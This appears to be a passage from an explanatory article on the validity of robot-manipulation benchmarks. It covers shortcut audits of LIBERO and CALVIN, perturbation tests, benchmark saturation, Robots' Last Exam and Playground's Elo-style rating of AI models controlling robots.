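A month earlier, Artificial Analysis had previewed AA-Robotics, a physical test in which language models control robot arms in its laboratory. The friction, camera images and delays are real, so a success shows that a robot did the task. But an arm bolted to a table can't show whether a model can make a robot walk to a shelf with a box, and someone has to put the objects back after every trial. The simulated test is better for comparing many models in varied rooms. It can also show how well a model learns from practice, although some of what the model writes in its notes may be true only of the simulator.

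The two tests use different robots and different tasks, so the gap between a model's two scores doesn't measure the simulator's error. The same problem arises with GPT-6.2 Astra's success rates of 61% on the simulated humanoid and 41.2% on Ember-0's physical arms. According to 量子位, Ember-0 includes pulling a towel to bring a distant soft toy within reach and tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. Those tasks might be harder than playing a toy piano, whether simulated or physical. To measure the error, researchers would have to test the same models on the physical arm tasks and on a simulated copy of them. The 90 dishwasher episodes imply that nine models were tested on the humanoid, and a correlation across nine models would be more convincing than RoboLab's across four.

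GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on laundry in simulation than in the real world. It spread out a real T-shirt with two arms on Ember-0, but couldn't get one simulated garment from a chair into a machine's drum. The cause could be the simulated humanoid's hands, the walk to the machine or the simulated cloth. Testing two fixed arms on the same simulated laundry would rule out the hands and the walk.

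## Whether a high score shows general skill

Suppose a laboratory tests robots on the mug task and always puts the mug in exactly the same spot. A robot could pass with its cameras switched off by replaying one recorded movement. The test is *repeatable*, because the robot would pass again the next day and in any other laboratory that copied the set-up, but a pass doesn't show that the robot can find a mug.

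*Validity* is the extent to which a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. A high score is stronger evidence of a skill when systems without the skill rarely reach it. Suppose skilled robots pass a test 90% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that a robot is skilled by 18 if unskilled robots pass 5% of the time, but by only 1.5 if they pass 60% of the time.

A score can support a narrow claim without supporting a broader one. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) put the reliability of some warehouse robots above 99%, in buildings that companies can design around the robot. That is good evidence about warehouse work but poor evidence about kitchens, and Rivière and Denain warn against assuming that a robot can handle new objects or places unless someone has shown it. For example, Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key in a lockbox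 and in a door, but the company didn't show it opening any other locks.

### High scores without reading the instruction

In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (June 2026), Jiang, Tan and colleagues examined what scores on five popular simulated benchmarks are evidence of. They audited LIBERO, CALVIN, RoboCasa, RoboTwin 2.0 and SimplerEnv, the benchmark from the SIMPLER project. LIBERO is the most popular, and 79 papers reported results on it in March 2026 alone. The ideal test would compare each benchmark's ranking of policies with a ranking on representative real tasks. The researchers considered this impractical because there is no agreed set of such tasks and retraining every policy on the same data would cost too much, so they used four cheaper diagnostics.

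One diagnostic tests for *shortcuts*, which are ways to score high without the skill. LIBERO gives each policy a written instruction, and its four suites of ten tasks are supposed to require understanding it. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model that could not read, with about 90 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model received a code for each task, so it might learn what to do for "task 3" without seeing the words. The last column below gives the best published result, excluding policies that used reinforcement learning.

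| Benchmark | Small model | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, Spatial suite | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO, Object suite | 100% | 100% |
| LIBERO, Goal suite | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO, Long suite | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, most common version | 3.24 of 5 tasks | 4.78 of 5 tasks |
| RoboTwin 2.0, standard scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0% | 97.9% |

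OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters, scored between 54% and 88% on the same LIBERO suites. The small model couldn't follow a new instruction, because a new instruction would have no code. A high LIBERO score is therefore very weak evidence that a policy understands language or has learned anything general from large amounts of robot data.

The small model still has some skill, since it must use camera images to guide a simulated arm to the right object. LIBERO scores remain reasonable evidence of that narrower ability. The comparison also slightly favours the small model, because Jiang and colleagues tuned it for each suite, tested several saved versions on that same suite, and reported the best one.

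A policy with a high LIBERO score may well be capable, but the score can't distinguish it from one that isn't. Similarly, someone could pass a written driving test by memorising the answers, so passing isn't evidence that they can drive, even though many people who pass are good drivers.

### Records too close to call

New policies often set a LIBERO record by a fraction of a percentage point. Jiang and colleagues used only the averages that papers publish to test whether record claims on four benchmarks were statistically significant. They could show significance for 19.8% of the claims on LIBERO, 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0.

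The average often isn't enough to tell whether a LIBERO record is a real improvement, so this doesn't mean that four-fifths of the records are false. Suppose two policies attempt the same 500 trials, and the old one succeeds in 480 and the new one in 485. The published averages are 96% and 97%, whichever trials each policy failed. If the new policy succeeded wherever the old one did and in five more trials, two equally good policies would produce a result that favourable only about 3% of the time. But if the two policies failed in completely different trials, the new one succeeded in 20 that the old one failed and failed in 15 where the old one succeeded. Equally good policies would produce a result that favourable about a quarter of the time.

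Jiang and colleagues recommend publishing the result of every trial, which would settle most of these cases with almost no extra work. It would help less with LIBERO's other problem, that a policy at 99% can gain only one more percentage point. This is partly why the figures for RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 are higher, since fewer teams have competed on them and the gaps between successive records are larger.

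### Blocks that always start in the same place

In CALVIN's most common version, a policy learns in three simulated table scenes and is tested in a fourth. Each trial is a chain of five instructions, and the score is the average number completed. The blocks on the table can start anywhere within a range during training, but in the official test they always start in the same positions.

Jiang and colleagues moved the blocks to other positions within the training range and changed nothing else. The policy X-VLA dropped from 4.17 tasks to 3.14. An older policy, GR-1, lost 0.75 tasks, and RoboFlamingo lost 0.50. The researchers note that later policies lost more, as one would expect if teams had gradually tuned their policies to the test. But the trend is weaker when each loss is measured as a percentage of the policy's original score. X-VLA lost 25%, and RoboFlamingo lost about 20% if it started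 near its published 2.48.

The researchers also checked whether policies had memorised individual test cases. For LIBERO, they generated new starting arrangements with the benchmark's own software and ran 10,000 trials per policy. Success rates changed by less than one percentage point for all three policies. New instruction sequences changed CALVIN scores by at most 0.11 tasks. The policies had therefore adapted to the test's narrow conditions rather than to individual cases, so new cases generated under the same conditions would not reveal the problem.

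SimplerEnv gave a more mixed result. One task is to stack a green block on a yellow one. The two lower-scoring policies did much worse when the instruction asked for yellow on green. The two higher-scoring policies handled that change but did much worse when the target block stood on another block rather than the table. Both situations were about as common in the training data as the official ones. The single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so the better policies may have learned to act as if every block sits on the table.

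### Training beside the test

SimplerEnv tests policies in simulation, but its standard training data comes from real robots. A high score therefore looks like evidence that a policy can handle a large change in visual input. X-VLA, a 900-million-parameter model trained on a wide range of real and simulated data, succeeded in 92 of 96 trials.

The rules don't restrict the training data, however. Jiang and colleagues recorded 120 scripted demonstrations in the simulator and trained a separate policy of 22 million parameters for each task. Together these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, in scenes that barely differed from those in the demonstrations.

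This also limits what we can conclude from the small model's 0% on SimplerEnv. Its failure shows only that one shortcut doesn't work, and another shortcut did work here. The earlier agreement between SIMPLER's simulated scores and real ones may not apply to the 22-million-parameter policies either, because that agreement came from policies that had learned from real robots. Organisers could restrict the training data or require teams to report how closely it resembles the test.

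The audit's main weakness is that some of its checks cover only a few policies. Many teams don't release both a trained policy and the script that produced its published score, so nobody else can rerun the test with the blocks moved.

### Changing one condition at a time

Another way to test validity is to change one feature of a familiar task and see whether the score drops. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with LIBERO, testing ten trained policies under seven kinds of change. The table below shows its results for OpenVLA-OFT and π0, along with two results from October 2026. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a version of the policy ABot-M0 on all 10,030 changed tasks, and *ΔWAM* (2026) introduced a policy of the same name, which succeeded in 87.8% of trials overall.

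| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.8% | – |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 83.9% | 91.2% |
| Layout of the objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | – | 58.4% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | – | – |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 65.7% | 60.9% |
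| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60.8% | 96.2% |

The first three policies do almost equally well on the original tasks, but π0 nearly always failed when the arm started in a different pose. ΔWAM scored 96.2% on the same kind of change, so learned policies can handle it. But ΔWAM did worse than OpenVLA-OFT when the layout changed, so a policy with a better total can still do worse on some kinds of change.

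Rewording the instructions lowered success only slightly because the policies were ignoring them and had learned which movement goes with which scene. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on the Object suite, and only the Long suite showed a large drop. They then changed the goal, for instance from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, because the policies usually still went for the original object.

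A score that stays high when the test is changed is evidence of skill only if the change matters to the task. A test of language needs to include both rewording the instruction, which should leave the robot's behaviour the same, and replacing the target, which should alter it.

Several policies did nearly as well as before when Fei and colleagues added distracting objects to the layout, but much worse when the target was in a new place. This suggests that the policies had learned where the target usually is rather than how to look for it.

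### What a fall in score means

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), another set of altered LIBERO tasks, attributes scores above 90% largely to "rote memorization". *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes LIBERO-PRO's standard protocol as changing the objects, their positions, the wording or the task itself, and running 200 trials for each combination of suite and change.

A fall in score alone doesn't establish memorisation. A policy that has only seen a table from one camera may have learned a real skill that depends on that view. Jiang and colleagues point out that LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO use conditions outside the training range, so a lower score may show only that the policy generalises poorly. When they moved CALVIN's blocks within the training range, the score still fell. The policy had had the chance to learn those positions, so this was evidence that it had become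 too specialised to the test. The replaced-target test is better evidence of memorisation than a fall from 95% to 30% with a new camera angle, because the robot visibly carries out the old task when its target has been replaced.

The altered task may also be harder. A new camera position can hide the target, as one of the bins did in PhAIL's picking test. *RoboSeed* warns that its kinds of change differ in difficulty, so ABot-M0's scores of 95% when the lighting changes and 61% when the starting pose changes don't prove that it is worse at geometry than at vision. Comparing two policies on the same kind of change is safer. Having a person operate the robot under the new conditions would show whether the task is still possible.

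By October 2026, the poor scores on LIBERO-PRO were out of date for the best systems. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 786 of 800 trials, while a trained policy in the same comparison scored 50%. GPT-6 Astra had camera images and a tool for converting points in an image into positions in the scene, but it didn't receive the objects' locations from the simulator. It also had prepared guidance, which contained no coordinates or movements that it could replay. Memorised movements can't explain that result. It is good evidence that the model can read an instruction, find the right object and move it in a simulator, but much weaker evidence that it could handle a slippery mug.

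### Tests that become too easy

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. LIBERO-PRO at first exposed weak policies, but about a year later, 800 trials on it produced only 14 failures. Other tests are also approaching saturation. Playground has tracked five benchmarks since January 2025. The best policy had a success rate of 80% or more on 25% of their tasks in August 2026, and on 43% by November. 量子位 reports that XDOF, which runs the Ember-0 test, expects models to saturate it before long, although the top score so far is 41.2%.

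Organisers usually replace a saturated test with a harder one. Robocurve, whose stated purpose is to provide independent benchmarks in place of unverified demo videos (Y Combinator, *Robocurve*), reportedly retired its RoboDojo tests after a near-perfect score on the first tier. If that score is the 97% result discussed earlier, the robot still failed to put the cap on a pen in 40% of trials. That task could still have distinguished a good robot from a better one, so it would have been worth keeping when the other five were retired.

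Scores can be near perfect on the first tier and still be poor on harder tasks. On the hardest part of RoboDojo-RC, for example, the best language model succeeded about 10% of the time. The first-tier result shows that models can mostly do those particular tasks, but readers can easily infer much more from a headline about it.

### Zero out of 16 in Robots' Last Exam

A few days after GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 took the top places in Playground's index, both reportedly scored zero on manipulation in a new test, Robots' Last Exam, though only in one of its two modes. According to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), the exam has 16 complete jobs in simulated workplaces, such as making milk tea, making coffee and scanning goods at a till. Each job specifies what the model must deliver but not the steps.

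In "Agent Mode", the model moves two free-floating grippers and a camera. Fable 5.2 completed five of the 16 jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. All nine models scored zero in "Embodied Mode", where they had to do the same jobs with a simulated two-armed mobile robot whose joints limit where the grippers can go.

Comparing the modes is useful because the jobs and models are the same. Fable's five successes show that it could work out what those jobs required and handle the simulated materials, so its score of zero with the robot body probably comes from having to control the joints and the base. Before the test, a reference program with access to the simulator's internal state completed every job, so the jobs are possible. That success explains the zeros only if the program had to use the same robot body.

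The ranking of the models is much less certain because each model attempted each job only once. Fable completed four more jobs than GPT-6.2 Astra, but even in the case most favourable to Fable, two equally good models would differ that clearly by chance about one time in eight.

The exam also tests 80 separate steps, each starting from a correctly prepared scene. Opus 5.5 completed 48.75% of them but only two whole jobs. A large gap would be expected even if errors didn't carry over from one step to the next. Each job has about five steps, and a model with a 48.75% chance of completing each step would complete all five about 2.8% of the time, or less than one of the 16 jobs on average. Opus 5.5 did better than this, perhaps because the easy steps were concentrated in a few jobs. 新浪科技 attributes the gap to small errors that carry over, such as coffee grounds that the robot didn't press down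 firmly enough, and these surely happen too.

GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with the simulated humanoid in the test by Artificial Analysis. This doesn't contradict its result in Robots' Last Exam, where it started fresh and had one attempt. In the Artificial Analysis test, the model could practise each task five times and keep its notes and code, and most tasks were much shorter. That score is therefore closer to a measure of what the model can learn to do, while the Robots' Last Exam score is closer to a measure of how well it would do a new job without practice.

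The organisers also checked the simulator by running the same programs in simulation and then on a real two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. On the real robot they succeeded 85.6% of the time, and each task's success rate was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. This is some evidence that the simulated water and bags behave realistically. But the check used a different robot from the exam, and it didn't test whether a model that can make simulated coffee could make real coffee, which would take many such steps in a row.

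### One rating for many benchmarks

When results vary this much, a single number for each system is appealing. Playground's Robot Intelligence Index provides one by treating each benchmark that two policies were both tested on as a contest between them. The ratings work like the Elo ratings described earlier, so they can predict how two policies would compare even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

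In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 2,051 and π0 had about 1,250. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by 10, so the 800-point gap gives the odds of 100 to 1 mentioned earlier. Playground concludes that progress has accelerated, because the leader's odds against π0 rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year.

Much of that acceleration comes from two models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which added 281 points in eight days and so multiplied the odds by five. Without them, the odds would have risen a little over 1.8-fold in three months, still faster than the previous year's average of about 1.24-fold per quarter. Playground's curve, on which the odds double every five weeks, is fitted to several leaders with odds near 20 to 1 followed by two big jumps. Playground projects that if the recent pace lasts another year, the best system would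 complete nine in ten of RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks. At the pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter.

The share of tasks that robots complete reliably rose from 25% to 43%. This is better evidence of rapid progress than the ninefold rise in odds, because it doesn't depend on the rating scale. Playground describes the rise in odds as a rise in "relative capabilities". That phrase is easy to misread, because a policy that scored one point higher than its rival on every benchmark would have excellent odds of outscoring it, even though its owner would barely notice the difference.

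Playground also compared the ratings of 21 language models with their scores on coding benchmarks. Ratings mostly rise with coding scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict. Playground believes that developers are now training their models specifically to control robots, though its public data can't confirm this. If so, the audit's last diagnostic applies here too, because practice on a wide range of robot tasks and practice on tasks very similar to the benchmarks could produce the same rating. GPT-6.2 Sol's rating also comes from a single robot benchmark, so any weakness is far less likely to have shown up.

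Even an accurate overall rating can't show which system is best at a particular job. On RoboColiseum, a simulated test distinct from the similarly named physical RoboColosseum, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% overall and GPT-6 Astra scored 75.99%. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the four language models tested beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space. But all four did worse than Paimon, a specialised policy, at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring.

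The scores also depend on the software around the model. In one RoboColiseum task, a model recognised a pot but gripped it badly. It lifted the pot with both hands after being told to hold the handles. In another task, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without the record. A model's rating therefore partly measures the work of the people who wrote the hints and connected the cameras.
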